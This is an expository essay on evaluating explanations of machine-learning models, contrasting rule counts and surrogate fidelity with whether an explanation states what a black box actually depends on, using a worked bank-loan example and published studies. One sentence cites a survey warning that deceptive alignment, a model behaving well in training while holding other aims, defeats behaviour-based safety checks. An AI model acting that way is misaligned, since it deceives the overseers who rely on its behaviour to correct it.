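# Rule counts, surrogate fidelity and the correctness of explanations of machine-learning models

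## How explanations are graded without asking people

Explainable artificial intelligence is the field of computer science that tries to make the decisions of machine-learning models understandable to people. A machine-learning model is a program that gets its behaviour from examples. A bank, for instance, can give a learning algorithm its records of past loans, and the algorithm returns a model that sorts new applicants into approvals and refusals. Many of the most accurate models are black boxes, meaning that their workings are hidden or too complex for anyone to follow. Researchers have built many methods for explaining black boxes, and anyone who proposes a new method has to show somehow that its explanations are good.

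Testing what people can do with explanations takes time and money, so researchers often grade explanations by formula instead. Two formulas are especially common for explanations made of if-then rules. The rule count is the number of rules, and fidelity is how closely the rules' outputs agree with the black box's outputs on some stated set of inputs. Fewer rules and higher fidelity are supposed to be better. An explanation can do well on both without being correct, that is, without stating what the black box's output actually depends on.

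### A bank, a black box and three explanations

Suppose 1,000 people apply to a bank for a loan. Of these, 100 live in a postcode on a certain list, 100 have defaulted on a loan, and 80 belong to both groups. The bank's model refuses exactly the applicants who live in a listed postcode, regardless of past defaults.

| Applicants | Number | Black box's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Listed postcode and past default | 80 | refuse |
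| Listed postcode, no past default | 20 | refuse |
| Past default, other postcode | 20 | grant |
| Neither | 880 | grant |

The bank's staff do not know any of this. They can feed in applications and read off decisions, and that is all. What they can do with those decisions is fit a surrogate, a simple and readable model that imitates the outputs of the black box and serves as its explanation. Schwalbe and Finzel (2021), in *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, describe the technique in just these terms: someone observes what goes into the black box and what comes out, and infers an explainable stand-in from that. Say the staff end up with three candidates:

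- **S1:** refuse if past default.
- **S2:** refuse if listed postcode.
- **S3:** refuse if listed postcode and past default; refuse if listed postcode and no past default.

Each of the three candidates is a rule set, an explanation made of if-then rules with one or more conditions each. In all three, anyone whom no rule refuses gets the loan. S1 is wrong about the model, but the staff could easily make this mistake because 80 of the 100 people the model refused have a past default. The mistake is also convenient, because a regulator would have questions about S2 that it would not have about S1.

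S1, S2 and S3 are global explanations, since each of them covers every applicant. A local explanation covers only the surroundings of one input. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, happen to use a rejected loan application as their example of the local kind: one person wants to know why the bank turned her down, and a surrogate fitted to the model's decisions on applicants much like her might answer. They suggest that global explanations matter most to someone looking for bias or for scientific knowledge, and local ones to someone who needs a justification for a particular decision. (Older papers can mislead here. In the 1990s "global" and "local" often distinguished rules about a whole neural network from rules about its individual units.)

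### Three kinds of evaluation, and a condition

The bank needs a way to choose among its candidates. When Doshi-Velez and Kim wrote, much of the field judged explanations by some version of "you'll know it when you see it". They wanted a firmer standard and sorted the possible tests by who takes part and what the participants do.

*Application-grounded evaluation* tests explanations with real users doing their real task. In the bank this would mean giving the rule sets to the staff who review refusals and seeing whether those staff catch more wrongful refusals. Doshi-Velez and Kim mention doctors who make diagnoses with a model's help, and a system of homework hints that researchers judge by students' later test results. They also ask researchers to compare the results with how much explanations written by people help others do the same task, which is a demanding baseline. A good result is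 strong evidence because the study directly measures what the system is meant to achieve, but such a study takes up experts' working hours.

*Human-grounded evaluation* still uses people but gives them a simpler task. The participants can be lay volunteers, which makes the study cheaper and the pool of participants larger. An experimenter can show volunteers two explanations and ask which is better. A more informative test is to give them an explanation and an input and ask for the model's output (forward simulation), or to reveal the output as well and ask what would have to change for the model to decide differently (counterfactual simulation). These tests can expose some errors in an explanation. A volunteer given S1 will predict a refusal for an applicant with a past default and an unlisted postcode, but the bank's model grants that loan. Asked what would have changed the decision for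 an applicant with a past default and a listed postcode, the same volunteer will wrongly answer "a clean record".

*Functionally-grounded evaluation* involves no people. It uses a formula as a proxy for the quality of an explanation, because the proxy is easier to measure than the quality itself. Even a modest study with volunteers needs money, time and often the approval of an ethics board, and a machine-learning researcher may have none of these.

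Doshi-Velez and Kim attach a condition to formulas that is easy to skip over. Formulas are most appropriate, they write, once somebody has already validated the class of models or the penalty in question, for example through experiments with people. They allow two further cases: a method that is not yet mature, and a situation in which experiments on people would be unethical. They then repeat the condition inside their own examples. A researcher may show that a new method yields sparser explanations than its rivals, but this "assumes someone has run human experiments to show that the regularizer is appropriate". (A regularizer is a penalty that the learning algorithm tries to keep low, such as one on the number of rules.)

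A formula can stand in for human judgment only if an earlier experiment has shown that its score tracks how well people understand explanations. Counting can establish that one rule set has three rules and another has nine, but somebody has to test whether people understand the three-rule set better. The result may not hold for other applications. Doshi-Velez and Kim list which proxies suit which applications as an open problem, and they expect the answer to vary with how much time the user has and how much the user already knows. A clinician at a bedside needs an explanation that works in moments, whereas an investigator of discrimination may be willing to spend hours on one. Experts may prefer a somewhat larger model that confirms facts they know to a smaller, more opaque one, even though a score based on size would favor the smaller model. To find out which proxies work where, Doshi-Velez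 and Kim imagine a large table with real tasks as rows, explanation methods as columns and measured performance in each cell, though they concede that every cell would be expensive to fill.

The condition fits the rule count better than it fits fidelity. A rule count is a stand-in for something about people, so people can validate it. Fidelity compares two programs. No volunteer can tell by reading S1 and S2 which one the bank's model follows, and many would find S1 more sensible. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) point to the same difficulty in *Unifying VXAI*, a review of ways to evaluate explanations. They note that somebody who meets a strange explanation cannot confidently say whether the explanation method has failed or the model itself is strange. They conclude that researchers should separate the question of whether people can follow an explanation from the question of whether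 it is true to the model. If fidelity is to be a proxy for correctness, researchers have to validate it on cases in which the black box's real reasons are known, rather than by asking people whether they like the explanation.

### Where the two scores come from

The pairing of "few rules" with "high fidelity" dates from work on neural networks in the 1990s, well before the current interest in explanation. Neural networks are models built from layers of simple units joined by weighted connections. On some problems they predicted better than programs that learned rules or decision trees, but what they had learned was stored in hundreds or thousands of numbers. Research on rule extraction tried to translate trained networks into rules. *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations* (Thrun) presented "compact sets of symbolic rules" as a promising remedy for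 networks that nobody could understand. *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks* (Craven, 1996) defined the task as producing a description that is "comprehensible yet closely approximates the network's predictive behavior". Researchers came to measure comprehensibility by the number of rules and the closeness of the approximation by fidelity.

Craven's thesis has a small example that shows what the early researchers were hoping for. A network has five yes/no inputs with the weights 6, 4, 4, 0 and −4, and it answers "yes" when the weights of the inputs that are switched on add up to more than 9. Three rules describe it completely:

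- yes if inputs 1, 2 and 3 are on;
- yes if inputs 1 and 2 are on and input 5 is off;
- yes if inputs 1 and 3 are on and input 5 is off.

Anyone can check these rules against the weights. In the middle rule, inputs 1 and 2 contribute 10, which passes the threshold. Input 3 can only add to that, input 4 adds nothing, and the rule requires input 5, the only one that subtracts, to be off. In this example, the rules are short, exact and taken directly from the model's internal workings.

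Searching through every possible rule does not scale. Each input can appear in a rule as "on", as "off" or not at all, so a network with *n* yes/no inputs has 3ⁿ possible rules of this form, which is 243 for five inputs and about 3.5 billion for twenty. Researchers limited the search in various ways, but some of their algorithms still returned rule sets too complicated to read.

Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, took a different route, which most work on surrogates has since followed. Their algorithm, TREPAN, feeds real and made-up inputs to the network, records the outputs and grows a decision tree that imitates them, without inspecting the network's internals. (A decision tree is a flowchart of tests that ends in a verdict, and every path through it amounts to a rule.) At each step, TREPAN extends the tree at the point with the most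 fidelity to gain, which it finds by multiplying the estimated share of inputs that reach a point by the estimated share of those on which the tree and network still disagree. In the experiments, it stopped at 15 internal nodes, the points where the tree applies a test. TREPAN was therefore designed to pursue fidelity and small size, the same qualities on which its output was then graded.

Craven and Shavlik defined fidelity as the percentage of test examples that the tree and the network classify the same way. They called comprehensibility "problematic to measure" and used the size of the tree to represent it, counting both the internal nodes and the symbols in the tests. For comparison, they ran C4.5, a standard program that learns trees directly from the data.

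| Data set | Fidelity of TREPAN's trees | Internal nodes, TREPAN / C4.5 | Symbols, TREPAN / C4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 94.1% | 11.8 / 17.5 | 20.8 / 17.5 |
| DNA promoters | 85.7% | 9.2 / 11.2 | 23.8 / 11.2 |
| Protein-coding DNA | 92.4% | 10.0 / 155.0 | 36.0 / 155.0 |
| Congressional votes | 95.9% | 11.2 / 20.1 | 20.8 / 20.1 |

TREPAN's trees have fewer nodes than ordinary trees on all four data sets, but more symbols on three of them. This is because TREPAN allows tests of the form "at least two of these three conditions hold", which count as one node but three symbols. Craven and Shavlik argued from these figures that their trees were as comprehensible as ordinary ones. They may well be right, and they were open about using size as a substitute for comprehensibility, but nobody in the experiment had to read a tree. Their use of this proxy was therefore not justified by the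 standard that Doshi-Velez and Kim set two decades later.

*Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules* (Andrews, Diederich and Tickle, 1995) reviewed the whole area. According to *Understanding the data*, an online overview of neural rule extraction, the survey compares extracted rules on four qualities: accuracy, fidelity, comprehensibility and consistency. Accuracy is how well the rules match the truth, such as whether a borrower repaid, while fidelity is how well they match the network's output, such as whether it refused the borrower. Rules that copy a bad model perfectly therefore have high fidelity and low accuracy. Consistency is whether repeated runs give equivalent rules.

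### How common the scores are now

Researchers have since applied the criteria of comprehensibility and fidelity beyond neural networks, to black boxes of every type. In *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models*, Bodria, Giannotti and colleagues (2021) define an explanation as an interface that is "both comprehensible to humans and an accurate proxy of the AI", and add that researchers normally tie comprehensibility to the complexity of the model. The complexity of a rule set is usually measured by two numbers, which *A Comparison Study on Rule Extraction from Neural Network Ensembles* gives as the number of rules and the number of conditions per rule.

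Dembinsky and colleagues made the best count of such scores, last searching databases in January 2025. They went through 1,459 publications, read 866 in full and kept the 362 that proposed a metric, or a variant of one, for grading explanations without human participants. They sorted these metrics into 41 groups, half of which draw on five publications or fewer. The group for the size of an explanation is the third largest, with 51 publications, and the group for agreement between a surrogate's outputs and the black box's has 34. Craven and Shavlik's paper is among the earliest in both groups, and eleven later publications also appear in both.

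The size group covers tree depth and the number of input features that other types of explanation single out, as well as rule counts. The review left out papers that merely applied an existing metric, so 51 and 34 count how often researchers invented or modified such a score. Far more papers must have used one. Dembinsky and colleagues use "fidelity" to mean that an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning, and they call the agreement of outputs "output faithfulness". Craven and Shavlik's narrower use of "fidelity" is safer because it does not build the hoped-for conclusion into the name of the measurement.

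Dembinsky and colleagues still favour formulas over the practice that formulas are meant to replace, in which a method's inventors print only a few explanations that look convincing. They also hold that no formula can replace testing whether people can use an explanation. Their review deliberately excluded studies with human participants, so we cannot tell from it how many of the 41 groups have met Doshi-Velez and Kim's condition.

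## What it means for an explanation to be correct

Suppose the bank's staff settle on S1 and send the regulator a sheet of paper that reads "refuse if past default". They could mean four different things by it:

- *The output claim:* the black box gives these outputs. It refuses people with a past default and grants everyone else a loan.
- *The dependence claim:* the outputs depend on these inputs. A refused applicant would have got the loan with a clean record and everything else unchanged.
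- *The mechanism claim:* the black box computes its outputs in this way. It looks up the default record and turns it into a decision.
- *The world claim:* the world works like this. People who have defaulted before are likely to default again.

S1's output claim is nearly true. S1 agrees with the model on 960 of the 1,000 applicants (the 80 with both marks against them and the 880 with neither), a fidelity of 96%. Its dependence claim is false, because changing only an applicant's default record never changes the model's decision, while changing a listed postcode to an unlisted one always turns a refusal into a loan. S2 has a fidelity of 100% and its dependence claim is true, but its decisions differ from S1's for only 40 of the 1,000 applicants. The world claim behind S1 may well be right, but nobody can tell from the model's decisions, which contain no information about who repaid.

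*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) describes the same mistake in a higher-stakes case. COMPAS is a secret commercial program that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS, found that this model relied on race, and accused COMPAS of relying on race too. But age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, so a surrogate can imitate COMPAS by using race whether or not COMPAS does. Rudin thinks it entirely possible that COMPAS makes no use of race beyond those correlations, but has not shown this, and the surrogate cannot settle the question. Rudin would call such models "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

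### Correctness is about dependence

An explanation is correct if its dependence claim is true. "Depends" has an exact meaning here. Write *f* for the black box, and split its input into one feature and the rest. The output depends on the feature if there are two values *a* and *b* of it, and some setting *r* of everything else, for which

*f*(*a*, *r*) ≠ *f*(*b*, *r*).

If no such values exist, the feature is idle, and an explanation that gives it a role is wrong. A correct explanation also has to state correctly how the output changes. "Refuse unless listed postcode" names the right feature but reverses its effect. S3 meets both requirements, though a little clumsily. Both of its rules mention past defaults, but together they cover every applicant with a listed postcode, so the default record never affects the result.

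People usually need the dependence claim. In the United States, a lender that rejects an applicant must send a notice of the principal reasons. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) argues that both the wording of the regulation and the purpose of the law require these to be the reasons the decision was actually based on. An applicant who got a notice based on S1 might spend years repairing a credit record and then be refused again.

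Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, used real loan data to compare two versions of Shapley values, a game-theory formula that divides credit for a model's output among its input features. The interventional version breaks the correlations between features, so it credits only those the model uses. The observational version keeps the correlations, so it can also credit an unused feature that is correlated with a used one. Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict loan default, ranked each applicant's features by each version, and replaced up to ten of them with their average values, one after another. The predicted risk fell much further with the interventional ranking. The algebra more or less guarantees that result for a model this simple, but the experiment shows how much less applicants reduce their predicted risk when they act on an explanation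 that credits unused features.

Sometimes the mechanism claim matters as well. Two programs could both refuse exactly the listed postcodes, one because it stores the list and the other because it refuses postcodes whose average income, which it looks up in a table, is below a threshold. S2 is correct for both, but if somebody updates the income table, only the second program's decisions change. People who want to repair a model, or predict how it will behave after a change, therefore need to know how it works inside.

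Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, draw a similar distinction for neural networks. An explanation has behavioural faithfulness when it gives the same outputs as the model, and explanatory faithfulness when its intermediate results also match the model's, layer by layer. Explanatory faithfulness is most needed where behaviour may mislead. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, warn that safety measures based on behaviour are not robust to deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training but has different aims. The distinction between behaviour and internal workings is not absolute, however, because, as *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) points out, researchers often work out what an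 internal part does by interfering with it and watching the model's behaviour.

### Convincing, usable and familiar explanations

Correctness is a relation between an explanation and a black box. Several other qualities that people look for in explanations are relations between an explanation and its reader. Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2019), in *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, define three of them, each as a comparison between two models:

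- One model is more *comprehensible* than another if people make fewer mistakes when they apply it to new cases.
- It is more *justifiable* if it violates fewer of the constraints that come from the user's prior knowledge.
- It is more *plausible* if the user is more likely to accept it.

In the scheme of Fürnkranz and colleagues, people have to comprehend a model before they can check whether it is justifiable, meaning that it agrees with what they know, and a model that fails this check will not be plausible. The rule that temperatures rise on odd-numbered days and fall on even-numbered ones is comprehensible, because anyone can apply it, but hardly justifiable. The rule that tomorrow will be about as warm as today is both comprehensible and justifiable, yet few people would accept it as the explanation of a weather forecast. Fürnkranz and colleagues also give rules for predicting whether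 a city is pleasant to live in. Users rated "many events take place" highly but gave low ratings to a rule that counts the city's bands and the airlines founded there in 2000, although that rule is also easy to apply and contradicts nothing that people know.

None of these definitions refers to the black box. S1 and S2 have one condition each and are about equally comprehensible. S1 is more justifiable, and probably more plausible, because every loan officer knows that past defaulters are a risk. A "mistake" in applying S1 means departing from S1, so a volunteer could make no mistakes and still be wrong about 40 of the bank's decisions.

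Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, say that a plausible but incorrect explanation may be the worst case, because people will act on it. Their example is a judge who sees a prediction of reoffending together with a convincing but false explanation of it. They also show that an explanation can be useful without being correct. A tool could explain a text classifier's outputs by highlighting random meaningful words whenever the classifier is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust outputs with highlighted punctuation, and their decisions would improve, but they would learn nothing about why the classifier decides as it does.

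### One word for several claims

The literature does not use "correctness", "faithfulness" and "fidelity" consistently. *Evaluating Explainability* (2025) defines fidelity as agreement with the mechanisms behind a prediction, and lists "faithfulness" and "truthfulness" as synonyms. *Trustworthy AI in Digital Health* (2026) defines fidelity as how well an explanation approximates the black box's predictions, but the measures it lists for fidelity include scores that test stated reasons by changing the input. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats correctness, faithfulness and fidelity as one property. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a review of how researchers evaluate explanations, separates correctness from agreement between a surrogate's outputs and the black box's, which it places under completeness.

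The confusion misleads readers when a number reported in one sense of "fidelity" is read in another. If S1 is reported to have a fidelity of 96%, a reader who takes fidelity to mean agreement with the underlying mechanism will conclude that S1 gets the reasons almost entirely right. That conclusion assumes that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. Jacovi and Goldberg found this assumption beneath much of the literature and stated it explicitly without endorsing it. The bank's two programs, with their list and income table, are a counterexample.

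The opposite confusion also occurs. *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023) reserves "faithfulness" for the process inside the model, and concludes that existing tests of written explanations do not measure it because they use only outputs. Someone could still learn a good deal about dependence from those tests.

### Explaining the model and explaining the world

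High fidelity also tempts people to treat a surrogate as a description of the world. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, tested this with neural networks that predict a number, such as a person's medical costs. The surrogate *g* is the linear function that comes closest to the network *f*, and the *linearity score* measures how close it comes:

λ(*f*) = 1 − E[(*f*(*x*) − *g*(*x*))²] / Var(*f*(*x*)).

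The numerator is the average squared gap between surrogate and network, and the denominator is how much the network's own outputs vary. A score of 1 means a perfect match, and 0 means that the surrogate does no better than a constant guess at the network's average output. As a check, Eshbaugh trained a network on the wavy curve *x*·sin(*x*), which no straight line can follow, and the score came out at −0.01. Putting the true values in place of *f* turns the formula into R², the usual measure of how well a model predicts the real thing. On a set of medical insurance records the results were:

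| Model | Judged against | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Linear surrogate | the network's predictions | 0.92 |
| Neural network | real costs | 0.87 |
| Plain linear model, fitted to real costs | real costs | 0.78 |
| Linear surrogate | real costs | 0.67 |

The surrogate is a close copy of a good model, but it predicts costs less accurately than a linear model fitted directly to real costs, without the network. This is partly unavoidable, because the directly fitted model has the smallest squared error of any linear function, including the surrogate, on the data used to fit it.

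The size of the gap, 0.11, is odder. If both linear models are exact fits and all the scores come from the same data, a linear correction could remove 0.11 of the network's 0.13 error. That would raise its score from 0.87 to 0.98, which is hard to believe for medical bills. Part of the gap probably comes from how Eshbaugh fitted or scored the models.

In a second experiment, Eshbaugh trained a network on California house prices from the middle 80% of the income range, then tested it on the top and bottom tenths as well. The linearity score, which measures the surrogate's fidelity to the network, was about 0.65 both in the middle and at the top. But the surrogate's typical error in predicting prices was 0.199 larger than the network's in the middle and 0.086 smaller at the top.

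People who study the world may want explanations that would be incorrect as accounts of a model. Chen and colleagues simulated a search for genes that affect a drug response, with 40 causal genes among 1,000. The observational version of Shapley values found more of the causal genes because it spreads credit over correlated genes rather than only the few that one model happened to pick.

### Hard cases

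Suppose that in the bank's records the people from listed postcodes are exactly the people with past defaults. S1 and S2 then agree on every applicant in the records, both have a fidelity of 100%, and past decisions cannot distinguish them. S1 is still incorrect, because the definition covers what the model would do with an applicant who meets only one of these conditions. The staff can test this by making up such an application and running the model on it. Chen and colleagues found a milder form of this problem in health survey data. They trained a model to predict deaths within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. Body mass index was not an input, but observational Shapley values still attributed part of the prediction to it because it is correlated with waist size and the other inputs.

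The definition is awkward to apply when two features cannot vary independently, such as a postcode and a district code derived from it. A model may use only one of them, and the definition still identifies that one, but the test requires an applicant who could not exist. The distinction is useless to someone who wants to know how to get a loan, but it can help someone debugging the program.

An explanation may also be true but incomplete. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* describes correctness as "nothing but the truth" and completeness as "the whole truth". Rudin gives an example using images highlighted to mark the regions a classifier relied on. For one photograph of a dog, the highlighting that supports "Siberian husky" looks essentially the same as the highlighting that supports "transverse flute". Both images may mark the correct regions without showing how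 the classifier used them.

A rule set can omit less than a statement such as "the postcode matters" and still be correct. If the bank's model also refused every loan above a million, that statement would still be true, but S2 would be false, because it grants a loan to everyone its rule does not refuse, including people who ask for more than a million.

An explanation can be correct even when the model it explains is faulty. Gilpin, Paley and colleagues (2022), in *"Explanation" is Not a Technical Term*, mention a cancer classifier whose highlighted images pointed to the hospital's name printed on the scan. The model was faulty, but the explanation was correct and valuable. Jacovi and Goldberg rule out judging faithfulness by the answers people think the model should have given, because a method has to explain wrong predictions just as well as right ones.

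A single decision can be harder to explain correctly than a whole model. Suppose a model refuses applicants who have a listed postcode or a past default, and one applicant has both. Changing either feature alone would still result in a refusal, even though both matter, so someone has to decide to change them together. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the general idea of faithfulness doesn't settle such choices, and that they have to be made according to what the explanation is for.

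### Is there a true explanation to compare with?

Many researchers object that correctness, however well defined, is unattainable because nobody has the true explanation of a real black box. Jacovi and Goldberg add that people cannot supply it, because they would not need an explanation if they understood the model. They also call strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn". They argue that an explanation loses information by simplifying, so it must be wrong on some inputs, and researchers should measure degrees of faithfulness instead. Rudin similarly argues that an explanation that agreed perfectly with the black box would make the black box unnecessary.

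Both arguments fit large networks better than they fit the bank. A model can be a black box because its owner keeps it secret, and a secret model may be simple enough for one rule to describe it fully. The arguments also concern explanations that cover every input, whereas someone who states only one dependence leaves out information without saying anything false. It still makes sense to speak of degrees of correctness, provided they measure how well an explanation captures the model's dependences and not just how well it matches the outputs.

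When the correct explanation is unknown, researchers can instead test explanation methods on models whose decision rules they know by construction. Baer and colleagues, for example, simulated a classifier and so knew exactly which stretch of each input decided the output. Training a model on artificial data is less safe, because the model may learn something other than the pattern the designer put there. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, therefore remove parts of the input and record how the trained model's output changes. They object to hand-written classifiers because these can only test explanation methods that work from inputs and outputs. This limitation does not matter for surrogates, which are fitted only to inputs and outputs.

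Dembinsky and colleagues found that the groups of metrics that rely on known reasons did not cover surrogates. They suspect this is because several equivalent surrogates may exist, with no single true one. S2 and S3 are such a pair. A tester doesn't have to choose between them, because the test is whether each gets the role of the postcode and the default record right, and both do.

*Would this change your answer?* (2026) argues for caution in moving from artificial models to real ones. Explanation tools are most needed where nobody can check the answer, so it recommends that researchers first try them on questions of the same form whose answers are known. Success there gives some reason to trust a method, though the real model may be harder to explain. There is little reason to believe a method's explanation of a model nobody understands if it names the wrong reasons even when the right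 ones are known.

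## What rule counts measure and what they leave out

The rule count is one of several size scores, which also cover conditions, features and the overlap between rules. According to Zhang and Gionis (2020), in *Diverse Rule Sets*, early researchers wanted rules with few conditions, and later ones also wanted few rules. *Interpretable Decision Sets*, by Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec, then added a preference for rules that do not overlap. Finding out whether any of these properties helps people understand a rule set requires studies of readers, but the formulas are enough to determine whether they make it more correct.

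### The formulas

Take a rule set *R* with *M* rules, *r*₁ to *r*_M, and a collection of *N* inputs, such as the bank's 1,000 applicants. Write length(*r*) for the number of conditions in a rule and cover(*r*) for the set of inputs that meet all of them. The usual scores are:

- *Number of rules:* *M*
- *Total conditions:* length(*r*₁) + … + length(*r*_M)
- *Average length:* total conditions / *M*
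- *Maximum length:* the largest length(*r*ᵢ)
- *Distinct features:* the number of different features that *R* mentions
- *Fraction uncovered:* 1 − |cover(*r*₁) ∪ … ∪ cover(*r*_M)| / *N*
- *Fraction overlap:* 2 / (*M*(*M* − 1)) × Σ |cover(*r*ᵢ) ∩ cover(*r*ⱼ)| / *N*, summed over all pairs *i* < *j*

The last score is the share of inputs that two rules both cover, averaged over all pairs of rules. Overlap is a nuisance because two rules may give different predictions for the same input, and then a tie-breaking procedure outside the rules is needed.

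The three loan explanations score as follows:

| | S1 | S2 | S3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of rules | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Total conditions | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Average length | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Maximum length | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Distinct features | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Fraction uncovered | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Fraction overlap | (one rule) | (one rule) | 0 |
| Correct for the bank's model? | no | yes | yes |

S1, the wrong explanation, has the same scores as S2. It scores better than S3 on the first five measures, although S2 and S3 give the same decision for every possible applicant.

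S3 is S2 with its one rule split in two by a feature that makes no difference. Splitting S2 by ten irrelevant yes/no features gives 1,024 rules with 11 conditions each, and these 11,264 conditions still describe the same function. The rule count is therefore a property of how the function is written.

Real algorithms can also return more rules than necessary. *NN2Rules* (Lal and Mithal, 2022) presents an algorithm that turns a neural network into an exactly equivalent set of rules. In its example, a toy network recognises ripe tomatoes, which come in two colours and three sizes. The algorithm returns two rules, "ripe if red and big" and "ripe if red and medium", where one rule, "ripe if red and not small", would do.

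### What the algorithm pursues and what the user decides

Some algorithms include the size scores in their search for rules. Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec's algorithm learns decision sets, which are unordered collections of if-then rules, by maximising a weighted sum of seven rewards. One reward is the number of candidate conditions minus the number of rules, so each extra rule lowers it. Other rewards are lower when rules are long or overlap.

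MUSE, a system for explaining black boxes, treats the rule count differently. Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2019), in *Faithful and Customizable Explanations of Black Box Models*, designed it to produce rules on two levels. An outer "if" picks out a group, such as patients over 50, and inner rules say what the black box does within that group. MUSE has seven measures of how readable and unambiguous the result is:

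| Measure | What it counts | Role |
|---|---|---|
| numpreds | conditions, outer and inner | the search prefers fewer |
| featureoverlap | features that outer and inner parts share | the search prefers fewer |
| ruleoverlap | inputs that two rules both cover, added up over pairs | the search prefers fewer |
| cover | inputs that at least one rule covers | the search prefers more |
| size | rules | limit set by the user (20 in the experiments) |
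| maxwidth | conditions in the longest outer or inner part | limit set by the user (7) |
| numdsets | different outer parts | limit set by the user (5) |

MUSE caps the number of rules but does not directly reward using fewer, though extra rules usually bring extra conditions. Its limit on width applies separately to the outer and inner parts of a rule, so a complete rule can have 14 conditions under a limit of 7.

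A reported rule set may be small partly because someone chose to limit its size. Zhang and Gionis let the user set a budget for the number of rules. Wang, Rudin and colleagues (2016), in *Bayesian rule sets for interpretable classification*, let users state in advance the size and shape they want, to match their field's idea of interpretability. The decision set for medical diagnosis in *Interpretable Decision Sets* has 12 rules, but its designers had tuned the method to produce at most 15. Users can reasonably control these things, but the rule count then reflects their preferences as well as the explanation.

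### The black box is not among the inputs

The main argument against reading anything about correctness into a size score is short:

1. To compute a size score, someone needs the rule set and, for coverage and overlap, a collection of inputs. Nobody has to run the black box.
2. Suppose the bank swaps its model for one that refuses exactly the people with a past default, and the same 1,000 people apply. Every size score of S1, S2 and S3 stays the same.
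3. S1 is now correct, and S2 and S3 are wrong.
4. A score that does not change when an explanation goes from wrong to right cannot measure whether it is right.

Only one of MUSE's formulas includes the black-box model. It measures fidelity by counting disagreements between the rules and the model. The formulas for the seven measures in the table above don't include the model.

"Completeness", the share of inputs that the rules cover, does not measure agreement with the model, because whether a rule covers an input does not depend on the model's output for it. If the bank's staff add "otherwise grant" to S1 as a written rule, S1 becomes 100% complete but is still wrong. Published groupings of scores can hide this. Vilone and Longo (2021), in *A Quantitative Evaluation of Global, Rule-Based Explanations of Post-Hoc, Model Agnostic Methods*, compared five rule-extraction methods on neural networks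 for 15 data sets and listed completeness among four metrics of agreement between the rules and the model.

In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) exploited this gap. They built a model for bail decisions that uses race and gender, then generated explanations of it with a version of MUSE. For some explanations, they removed race and gender from the conditions the search could choose from. They kept all seven measures, but none could detect the omission because none refers to the features the model uses.

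The size of an explanation may carry some information about the black box, because an algorithm derives the explanation from it. Lal and Mithal extracted exact rules from networks with only nine hidden units, and needed 182 rules for a network that evaluates cars but 12,802 for one that predicts income from census records. The difference presumably reflects the networks and their inputs, but it also reflects the algorithm, which considers features in a fixed order and, as Lal and Mithal acknowledge, breaks rules into fragments as a result. Knowing that a black box is complicated is not enough to determine whether a particular short explanation of it is true.

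Size could also correlate with correctness across many explanations, even though it does not measure it. The direction is hard to guess, because a longer rule set has more chances to name a feature the model does not use, but also more room for all the features that matter.

### Choices that move the count

Even as a measure of the text alone, a rule count depends on conventions that papers settle in different ways.

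In a rule list, each rule after the first begins with "else if", so it applies only when all the earlier rules have failed. Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec print a list of six rules for diagnosing patients beside a decision set of seven. As printed, the list's rules have 3, 1, 2, 2, 1 and 1 conditions, an average of 1.7, while the set's rules average 2.6. But their definition of length for a list adds the conditions of all earlier rules to each rule, because a reader has to know that those rules failed. Under that definition, the list's rules have lengths of 3, 4, 6, 8, 9 and 10, and their average of 6.7 is more than twice the set's.

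Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec's count includes unwritten conditions for rule lists but not for rule sets. There is good reason to count these conditions, but it applies to many sets as well. Yang and van Leeuwen (2024), in *Probabilistic Truly Unordered Rule Sets*, point out that most supposedly unordered rule sets have a hidden order. When two rules conflict, the higher-ranked rule wins, so the other has an unwritten condition that the higher-ranked rule does not apply. Decision sets work like this. In Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec's experiments, either the tie-breaker or the default settled between 14% and 22% of cases, depending on the data.

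The paper's published figures are also hard to reconcile with the definition. If each rule in a list of 32 has only one condition, the lengths under that definition run from 1 to 32, so the average is at least 16.5 for any list of 32 rules. Yet the paper reports an average of 8.60 for one such list, against 3.17 for the decision set. These two numbers match the paper's claim that its rules are up to 63% shorter than those of rival lists, so it is unclear which way of counting was used for that claim.

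S2 decides 900 of the 1,000 applications by an unwritten default rule, "otherwise grant". Lakkaraju and colleagues leave the final "else" out of a list's count, and Lal and Mithal count only the rules for the positive verdict. With its default written out, S2 has two rules. The count can also depend on which verdict is the default. If a model refuses anyone with a listed postcode or a past loan default, describing it takes two rules besides the default when the default is to grant. When the default is to refuse, it takes only one, "grant if unlisted postcode and no past loan default".

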